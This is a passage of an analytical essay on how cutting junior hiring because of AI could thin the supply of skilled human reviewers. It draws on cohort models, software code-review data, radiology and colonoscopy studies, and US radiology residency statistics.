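| End of year | Cut for five years | Cut until the shortage appears | Cut for good |
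|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 98,400 | 98,400 | 98,400 |
| 12 | 92,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| 15 | 92,000 | 87,200 | 87,200 |
| 20 | 92,000 | 87,200 | 79,200 |
| 32 | 92,000 | 87,200 | 60,000 |
| 37 | 100,000 | 95,200 | 60,000 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

The damage comes late and lasts a long time, but a short cut does limited harm. For any cut shorter than a career, the largest shortfall is

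percentage cut × years of cut / years in a career.

A profession that took on no juniors for a year would later have only 4 percent fewer seniors. If its intake instead fell by 19 percent for five years, matching the gap in the payroll data on young workers, it would later have 3.8 percent fewer. Modelling the shock as a cut in intake seems reasonable, since ProMarket reports that Swedish employers with high exposure to AI, like American ones, have mostly slowed hiring instead of laying juniors off.

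The eight quiet years are a problem in themselves. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, uses the term "capability masking" for the mistake managers can make in such a period: AI keeps output high, so they conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the output. Rohde's paper is a conceptual argument and measures nothing itself. But the delay in the example needs no mistaken theory of AI, only a manager who counts seniors and ignores trainees. (Catalini and colleagues' equation has no such delay, because experience there starts to fall as soon as practice does.)

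### Too few, then too many

Firms that ignore their trainees can also overcorrect. Suppose that in year 8 firms raise intake to 5,600, which is 40 percent above normal, and keep it there until they have 100,000 seniors again. The extra juniors begin to finish training in year 16, and the stock of seniors returns to 100,000 at the end of year 23. Firms then return to normal hiring, but eight large cohorts are still in training. The stock keeps rising until it reaches 112,800 at the end of year 31, a surplus as large as the earlier shortage. Firms that counted their trainees would have returned to normal hiring after the first eight large cohorts and had no surplus.

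Economists call this kind of cycle a cobweb. Richard Freeman described it in the American market for engineers in 1976, and the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains his model. When demand for engineers jumps, pay rises, because engineers take years to train. High pay attracts many students, who all graduate a few years later and push pay back down, so the next students choose other fields. Kuehn and Salzman add that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, so pay can rise sharply in the short term.

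Chemical engineering in the United States looks like an example. Control Global's *Prepare for scarce chemical engineering graduates* reports that graduates were hard to hire in the late 1970s, around 1990 and around 2007, and are becoming scarce again. Numbers at Oklahoma State University rose and fell with the national figures, so the swings were not just local. But the dates alone don't show that the training lag caused them, because swings in the industries that hire chemical engineers could produce much the same pattern.

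Students may also look further ahead than the simplest cobweb model assumes. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits American data reasonably well, and that enrolment is very sensitive to career prospects. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* found support for the same model in Canada. Students who look ahead should dampen the cycle, as would firms that count their trainees.

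Firms that look ahead may still produce a shortage of seniors. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which seniors and juniors do the same tasks at different speeds, and juniors become seniors by working. In an invented example, there are 120 tasks, and a senior can do two while a junior can do one. Each period, 60 percent of seniors leave and 30 percent of juniors become seniors. Then 30 seniors and 60 juniors do all the work, and both numbers stay constant.

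Now AI doubles what a senior can do. The 30 seniors can handle all 120 tasks, so firms hire no juniors. In the next period only 12 seniors are left, so firms need 72 juniors. The following period has about 26 seniors and 14 juniors, and the one after that has about 15 seniors and 60 juniors. The numbers gradually settle at 20 seniors and 40 juniors, the old ratio of two juniors per senior. Friebel and colleagues call the people who would have started during a hiring freeze a "lost cohort", while those who come next benefit from the shortage of seniors.

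In the basic model, firms allow this to happen because any of them can hire trained seniors on the open market, so a firm's junior hiring today doesn't affect its own future profits. In an extension of the model, seniors who rose within a firm are more productive there than outsiders, so a freeze on junior hiring lowers the firm's future value. A law firm whose partners know its clients well therefore has more reason to keep training juniors than a company whose code any good programmer could review.

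In the model, a smaller intake would be harmless if AI helped juniors learn twice as fast. Sixty percent of them would then become seniors in each period, so one junior per senior would be enough to keep the number of seniors steady.

### Later retirement, outside hires and teaching

A profession can partly fill a gap without training anyone if its seniors retire later. If everyone retired two years later from year 8 onwards, the profession would have 8,000 more seniors, which exactly covers the shortage from the five-year cut. Later retirement would help much less after a permanent cut, when the number of seniors would settle at 64,800 instead of 60,000.

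Firms can also hire people from abroad or from neighbouring fields. Skilled immigration can change the number of engineers in the United States within about a year, which makes cycles faster and changes in pay smaller, according to the National Academies (2016). Hiring from abroad helps less if AI leads firms everywhere to cut training at the same time. It also helps less in law, where a foreign lawyer may have to learn a different legal system before checking a contract.

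Because seniors spend time teaching juniors, the cut at first frees time for checking, which hides the shortage, but teaching later makes the shortage slightly worse. Suppose each junior takes up a fifth of one senior's time. By the end of year 7, the cut has reduced the number of juniors in training from 32,000 to 19,200, so seniors have about 3 percent more time for checking than normal. If firms then hire 5,600 juniors a year, there are 44,800 trainees and 87,200 seniors at the end of year 15. The number of seniors is then 13 percent below normal, and the time left for checking is 16 percent below.

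A profession may also come to need fewer seniors. *The Capability Transfer* divides work into a codified part, which juniors do, and a remainder, which seniors do. For a fixed amount of work, the number of seniors needed is proportional to

(1 − codified share) / output per senior.

If the codified share rose from 50 to 70 percent and each senior became 20 percent more productive, the number of seniors needed would halve. A profession with 100,000 seniors could then permanently cut intake by 40 percent and still have more than enough. This assumes the amount of work stays the same, which seems unlikely when AI makes it so easy to produce more.

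### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

The best evidence on how much more there is to check comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests that each engineer got merged. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.)

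The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

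Gan's formula for the share of work that people check predicts the fall in comments quite well. If each reviewer comments on as many pull requests as before, the share with a comment should fall to 39 × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19 percent. The median reviewer did keep commenting on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Doubling the work to be checked adds as much to each senior's load as losing half the seniors. In the cohort example, even the permanent cut doesn't halve the number of seniors within 32 years, and the five-year cut adds only 9 percent to each senior's load. Over a few years, then, growth in the work matters far more than the number of juniors a profession takes on. But the two effects multiply, so if the work doubled and the number of seniors also fell to 60,000, each senior would have 3.3 times as much to check.

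The thinner review did no visible harm at this company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Both are short-term measures that miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company let its developers use AI tools without limit and had many new repositories.

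Other software studies are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive developers may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

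*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI reviewers remove the difficulties caused by having more code to review. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they already have too much to review. In its survey, 89 percent of developers check whether the AI's comments are valid, which also takes time.

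### Who the juniors learn from

A head count doesn't measure seniors' skill, which in Ide's model depends on who taught them. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert he or she works for. Each expert's project contains *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* units, and the expert hires one novice for each remaining unit.

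In Ide's illustration, *N* is 2.7 and *I* is 1, so each working expert takes on 1.7 novices. Because there are as many experts as novices, the best 59 percent of experts train the entire next generation. If machines take over another half unit of routine work, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and the novices spread out over the best 83 percent of experts. Nobody is unemployed, but some novices now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to have trainees, so they have less to teach when they become experts themselves.

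In the long run, output grows in each period by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)^θ.

The exponent θ describes how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. At θ = 0.5, the value in the illustration, a quarter as many experts reach twice a given high skill level as reach that level. The growth factor per period falls from 1.7^0.5, or 1.30, to 1.2^0.5, or 1.10. If a period lasts ten years, as the model's discount factor suggests, annual growth drops from about 2.7 to 0.9 percent.

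In the example, machines are twice as productive as novices, so output immediately jumps to 68 percent above what it would have been without the extra automation. The gain shrinks to 41 percent after one period and 19 percent after two, and after three periods output is slightly lower than it would have been. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this decline, because novices can't pay them for the full value of the training.

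None of these figures is a forecast. The July 2025 version of Ide's paper does include a rough estimate. It assumes that the economy grew 2 percent a year before AI, that about two-thirds of this growth came from passing on tacit knowledge, and that people spend twenty years as novices and twenty as experts. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35 points. In the second case, output after a century is 16 to 20 percent lower than it would have been without the automation, even counting the initial gains. Ide said the estimate was not a formal calibration or an attempt to match the data closely, and it leaves out new junior roles and any boost AI gives to innovation. The main text of the 2026 version has only illustrative values.

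The result can also reverse. If an expert needs 1.2 novices per project instead of 1.7 but can run three projects in the time that two used to take, the expert trains more novices than before, and skill spreads faster. In Ide's extension with variable scale, this can't happen if total supervision time is the sum of the time spent on each task. The reversal requires machines that are much more productive than novices and a kind of supervision in which savings on some tasks make up for slow work on others.

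No one has yet tracked where the juniors affected by AI end up. Ide mentions press reports of graduates going to smaller, lower-tier firms. Ide also cites firmer evidence from ordinary downturns. Oyer, for example, found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. If the best firms stopped hiring beginners and weaker firms took them on, a profession could therefore keep its intake at 4,000 a year and still end up with worse reviewers.

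### When checking no longer pays

Scarcer reviewers could also lead people to check less. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* starts from a simple rule, which is that a check is worth making only if

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*.

Here *g* is how reliably an inspection distinguishes good work from bad, from 0 to 1, Δ*q* is the difference in value between the two, and *c* is the cost of the inspection. The paper is about identifying work that came from long human learning, but the same reasoning applies to finding errors. Suppose a faulty contract costs a client 1,000 dollars more than a sound one, and a reviewer's check is 80 percent reliable, so the check is worth up to 800 dollars. The firm pays for it at 600 dollars but stops if reviewers become scarce and the price rises to 900.

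A cut in junior hiring can start a feedback loop. Buyers who no longer check work pay one price for all of it, based on average quality. If careful work is worth 2,000 dollars, careless work is worth 1,000, and half the work is careful, they pay 1,500. A professional who needs 1,600 to do careful work stops offering it, so average quality drops and the price falls with it. Fewer people then have a reason to spend years learning the job.

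The loop also weakens the argument that higher pay will bring in more experts. When firms respond to expensive reviewers by checking less, demand for reviewers falls, so their pay rises less than the shortage alone would cause. Students then have less financial reason to enter the profession when it most needs them.

How far this goes depends on the consequences of an error. In medicine, the harm to patients makes Δ*q* so large that doctors still review AI-generated documents. In law, courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, which makes checking worthwhile. Checking has already slipped where stakes are lower or volume is higher. At least 50 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, contained made-up citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. This is evidence that volume overwhelms reviewers, but it doesn't show whether having fewer trained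 evaluators has begun to raise the cost of checks.

### Which numbers exist

Most of the values in these models are assumptions. Researchers have measured some of these quantities, though often for a different profession or a slightly different question.

| Quantity | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Training lag | The length of formal training, but not the time until someone can check difficult work alone |
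| Cut in intake | Employment of young workers in exposed jobs, but not entry into the training that leads to senior posts |
| Response of students to pay and prospects | Estimates for engineers in the United States and Canada |
| Growth in work per reviewer | A doubling at one software company |
| Movement of juniors to weaker mentors | Evidence from recessions, but only press reports for AI |
| Reliability of checks (*g*) | No general estimate, though detection failures and audit results could serve as proxies |

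A professional body could fill some of these gaps cheaply by counting its trainees each year, recording where they train, and asking its members when they expect to retire. It could then put this data into the cohort model and forecast a shortage of seniors eight years ahead.

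## Whether people can learn to check work they have never done

A forecast based on trainee numbers assumes that trainees will become competent reviewers. They may not if they only review first drafts written by AI.

The loss of junior work matters most if experienced people catch AI errors that beginners miss, and if they can do so because they have done the work themselves. There is decent evidence that experience helps, at least in medical imaging, but it is much harder to establish where the ability comes from.

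### Wrong suggestions for novices and experts

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

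| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong.

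A hospital could easily overlook what its experts contribute. Suppose its AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases and its radiologists perform as they did in the experiment. The inexperienced radiologists would rate 78.5 percent of all mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones 81.6 percent. A manager who compares overall accuracy would see a gap of about three points and may well decide that experience isn't worth paying for.

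The experiment may exaggerate the harm from bad advice. Sánchez points out that AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in twenty brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

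Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that these harmless spots were not aneurysms. With the AI's marks, they were certain in only 7 and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the marks. This looks better for experts than the mammography result, but with three readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

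The AI also helped the beginners, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. However, the researchers had picked scans in which the AI had found a real aneurysm, so a reader could do well on this measure by accepting every mark the AI made. A hospital that counted only missed aneurysms might conclude that its trainees had caught up with its specialists.

AI can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study worried little about such misses because they assumed the vendor had designed the software to catch nearly everything.

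Some of this deference is not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Teaching doctors about AI does not fully solve the problem. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

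Experts can also fail to use advice that is better than their own judgement. In one trial, fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, and half the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation in that trial, but if it is right, a doctor who can't make a diagnosis can't check it either. The same would probably apply to a legal argument.

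None of these studies shows that doing the work made the experts better. A radiologist with twenty years' experience has read many scans without AI, but has also had more teaching and has stayed in a job that less able colleagues may have left. To separate these causes, researchers have to assign people to different ways of learning.

### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Nearly all had been coding for at least four years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant that would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

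The quiz tested understanding of concepts, reading code and finding bugs, skills people need to supervise AI-written code. It left out writing code, where small syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a search. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which would be closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap appeared at every level of coding experience and was largest on questions about bugs.

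Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them on their own. The group with AI gained little speed, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could be chance. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the participants who had AI into six patterns of use.

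| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
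| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, but they still did the coding themselves. The two programmers in the last row are more relevant here because they let the AI write the code and still got the highest average score. If larger studies found the same, juniors might be able to learn a good deal by questioning finished work.

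Two people are too few to establish this, though. Everyone also chose their own way of using AI, so the people who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. All of them were already programmers, who could draw on years of writing code by hand to understand an unfamiliar library. Someone new to programming might not know which questions to ask.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour, participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and they were told to work as fast as possible. It therefore provides little evidence about what people would remember a year later, or how they would learn if their employer gave them time. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because writing a question for a chatbot at least makes people think about the problem.

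It can be hard to stop juniors from using AI when they are meant to train without it. In an early trial run by Shen and Tamkin, about 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did after clearer warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, but a law firm might hesitate to record its trainees' screens.

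In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. But in 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking seniors about syntax or which library to use, and asked instead about business rules, project conventions and system design. If seniors spend the time they save on those harder questions, juniors may get better teaching than before. The interviews did not test anyone's skill, so they can't show whether this has happened.

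### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on whether experts keep a skill they practise less. It covered 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4 percent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

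Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the introduction of AI.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20 percent, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the size of the drop weakens the critics' objection that this measure did not fall significantly. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, so any extra misses were probably mostly of less serious growths.

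The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how many adenomas they find. If the doctors hurried on days without AI, they may have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

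The clinics' schedule gives another reason for doubt. They switched the AI on or off depending on the date, and after the first hundred colonoscopies at each clinic, doctors did about 47 percent of the rest without it. If the decline was a loss of skill, doctors with decades of experience lost it within months while still doing almost half of their work unaided. Practice floors, which usually require much less unaided work, might not prevent such a loss. It seems more likely that at least part of the decline came from a change in attention, since doctors who get used to AI pointing things out may look less carefully when it is off. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI assistance.

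Other researchers read the colonoscopy evidence differently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". The Polish study can't show whether beginners will fail to learn the skill at all, a failure that Kay Wu calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Surgical trainees and robots

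Matt Beane's research on surgical training is closer to the problem of beginners, although the robots he studied did not replace anyone's judgement. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee helps and gradually does more of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console. Trainees then spend much of the operation watching, and the operation goes more slowly if the senior surgeon lets one take over.

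Some trainees became good at robotic surgery despite losing ordinary practice, through what Beane called shadow learning. They specialised early, practised on simulators, studied videos of operations and looked for chances to operate with little supervision. The loss of ordinary practice therefore favoured trainees who found their own way around the official programme, and a profession that needs hundreds of reviewers can't count on all of its juniors doing that.

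The comparison with AI has limits. Surgeons need to learn movements as well as judgement, and movements are hard to learn by watching. A junior lawyer who watches a partner critique an AI draft may learn more than a surgical trainee who watches a screen. But in both cases the senior has a similar incentive to work without the junior, because the job now gets done faster that way.

### Practice without the old junior work

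Evidence from schools supports the idea that some drudgery taught little. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills in computation and problem solving. Children apparently didn't need to do every long division by hand to learn mathematics. Margondai and colleagues add that AI could be different, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while generative AI can do the whole exercise.

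Shen and Tamkin came across the same distinction by accident. In one of their trial runs, programmers without AI lost a lot of time to basic Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. The researchers considered this a distraction, so they gave everyone syntax hints in the main experiment. People without AI still learned more than people with it. They could therefore be spared that drudgery and still learn, as long as they had to deal with errors in the part they were supposed to learn.

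Simulation can replace some real work. According to Gan and Gan, medical training that combines simulation with deliberate practice (repeated exercises aimed at particular weaknesses) has produced better results for specific skills than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. For example, a simulator might leave out some kinds of adenoma that a doctor needs to recognise.

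An AI tutor could explain concepts and refuse to write the answer. This would steer people towards the way of working that seven programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment chose for themselves. Russinovich and Hanselman's proposed beginner mode for coding assistants follows a similar idea. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments AI often improves people's work while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or worse, and that the result depends a lot on how the interaction is designed. So there is good reason to think that tutors can be better than ordinary assistants at building skill. But these experiments are much shorter than a professional's training, so they don't show whether a tutor can produce a competent reviewer.

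Finding planted errors may be the most useful exercise for future reviewers, because good AI makes too few real errors to learn from. Suppose a junior lawyer reviews 20 AI-drafted contracts a week for 50 weeks, and 1 percent contain a serious error. The junior will see ten such errors in a year and learn only from those that somebody notices. If the firm plants an error in every tenth contract, the junior will see a hundred more and can find out about each one the same day, an advantage that grows as AI improves.

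Before the first session of the aneurysm study, the researchers showed readers five cases in which the AI was right, to make them trust it. Wu would instead show trainee radiologists cases where AI failed, and have them read each image before seeing the AI's assessment. Both ideas are sensible, but Wu's essay doesn't include results from a programme that has tried them. Errors that seniors plant for training also cover only the kinds of mistake they think of, and tests of AI checkers have the same limit.

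### Medicine, software and law

Medicine has the best data, but hospitals have mostly measured how well doctors work with AI. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, nearly 106,000 women had breast screening with either AI-supported reading or the standard two readers. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the readers' workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. These results strongly support using AI in screening, but the reduced workload also leaves far fewer readings from which a trainee could learn. The reported results don't include how well readers do alone.

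Not every hospital benefits from AI polyp detection. Stanford's endoscopy unit tried a tool for three months, found adenomas in 40.1 percent of colonoscopies with it and 41.8 percent without it, and stopped using it. The unit already reports each doctor's detection rate and withdrawal time. A hospital that reported these figures separately for procedures with and without AI could spot a decline in unaided performance and see whether hurrying explained it.

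Shen and Tamkin have shown that using AI can reduce what people learn from a short software task, though some ways of using it may avoid this. Their quiz is a reasonable stand-in for reviewing code, but finding a bug in a short exercise is much easier than finding one in a large system. Microsoft's preceptor programmes could provide longer-term evidence if the company regularly tested its juniors without AI.

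The evidence for law is even weaker. The interviews with leaders of commercial firms and the story of the first-year lawyer who caught the bad citations suggest that beginners can do some checks and not others, but they don't measure how many errors anyone misses. A large firm could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of its trainees to draft contracts by hand two days a week while the others review AI drafts with planted errors. After a year, it could give both groups the same faulty contracts to check without AI.

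The people whose performance matters most, those who began their training or careers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, are not yet experts. A programmer who started work that month will reach Yu and Moon's six-year threshold in late 2028. An American who entered medical school in 2023 will finish the shortest residency in 2030.

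## What predictions of replacement did to the supply of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. His forecast became famous, and some of the students who have chosen radiology since then have already finished training. Radiology is a good place to check whether forecasts of replacement alone can deter people from training as experts.

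Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025, according to the New York Times, he said he had meant only image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient.

The United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than it had ten years ago, and employers want more. In March 2026 one job board listed 4,333 openings, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, as Jones (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. (The headline of that article mentions a shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are the technologists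 who take the scans.)

### Why the work did not disappear

Most of the AI tools that arrived do narrow jobs. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, uses software that moves likely fractures up the list of scans waiting for a report. The company says the average wait for a report on a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. With this kind of software, radiologists still read the scans themselves. Very few hospitals have handed core reading tasks to algorithms, according to RT Medical, a radiology technology vendor.

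Radiology caseloads grew 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging cheaper and faster. The number of radiologists grew by at most 10 percent, so each had at least 14 percent more work. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of RadAI, says its software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports. In a ten-hour shift, that would let a radiologist read about 11 percent more, slightly less than the increase in work.

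Payment and liability rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final read, and it is unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a diagnosis. The profession's survival is therefore weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, because hospitals would have needed radiologists in order to be paid even if Hinton had been right about the technology.

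Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors spend more time on such tasks when AI takes over some of the reading. Wachter adds in *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?* that software for reading mammograms may still need a human colleague for quality control and for the scans it can't sort out. That work takes an experienced radiologist, so it still requires a supply of trainees.

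### What students said

Many medical students took the forecasts seriously. In a survey at 32 American medical schools, AI dissuaded about one-sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, Becker's Hospital Review reports. About half of the students with radiology in their top three were still concerned about AI. Becker's summary gives no sample size, and the one-sixth figure leaves out any students whom AI attracted to radiology.

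*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2019 survey that asked 476 students in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, how they ranked radiology and how they would rank it if AI were not a consideration. In the first ranking, 125 students put radiology in their top three, compared with 139 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's cross-tabulation implies that 32 students dropped radiology from their top three because of AI, while 18 added it. Counting only the 32 would suggest that AI drove away 23 percent of interested students, but the net loss was 10 percent. Some of the switching may also be noise, since people don't always answer hypothetical questions consistently.

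Angkurawaranon, Inmutto and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at two Thai medical schools in early 2022, before ChatGPT, for *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*. Of the 352 students who responded, 29 percent agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology and 44 percent disagreed. The response rate was only 13.6 percent, and students who had never planned to enter radiology could also agree, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the field lost a trainee. About half of the students in a British survey from 2020 agreed with a similar statement, compared with a fifth in another study from 2024. Fear may have faded between those two surveys, but they covered different groups of students.

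A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, which RT Medical summarises, found that only 2.5 percent considered AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty. Another 57 percent reported a slight or moderate influence and 35 percent none. Among those interested in radiology, 13 percent said AI encouraged them and 33 percent said it discouraged them, though that 33 percent had not yet lost interest in the specialty.

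Respondents who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50 percent less likely to be interested in the field. RT Medical concludes that the belief alone is enough to change career choices. But a lack of interest in radiology could instead lead to the belief, because a student who prefers paediatrics has little reason to question a claim that radiology is doomed.

### What applicants did

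American medical graduates get their residency places through the Match, in which applicants and hospitals rank each other and a central programme pairs them each March. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, tracks the results for diagnostic radiology, the branch that mainly reads images. The number of applicants per place below is calculated from APDR's rounded percentages.

| Match | Places | Applicants per place | Unfilled places |
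|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 1.8 | 20 |

The dates do not fit well with the popular story that Hinton caused today's shortage by scaring students away. Bin Dahmash and colleagues note that American students' interest in radiology peaked in 2009, when 7 percent of final-year students applied, and was already declining before he spoke. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues report in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just when his forecast should have begun to deter applicants.

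If Hinton's prediction discouraged students from choosing radiology, the effect most likely shows in the dip in 2019 and 2020. Students who started a four-year medical degree in the autumn of 2016 would have reached the Match in 2020, the year with the most unfilled places. But only 3 percent of places stayed empty that year, and every place was filled in 2023.

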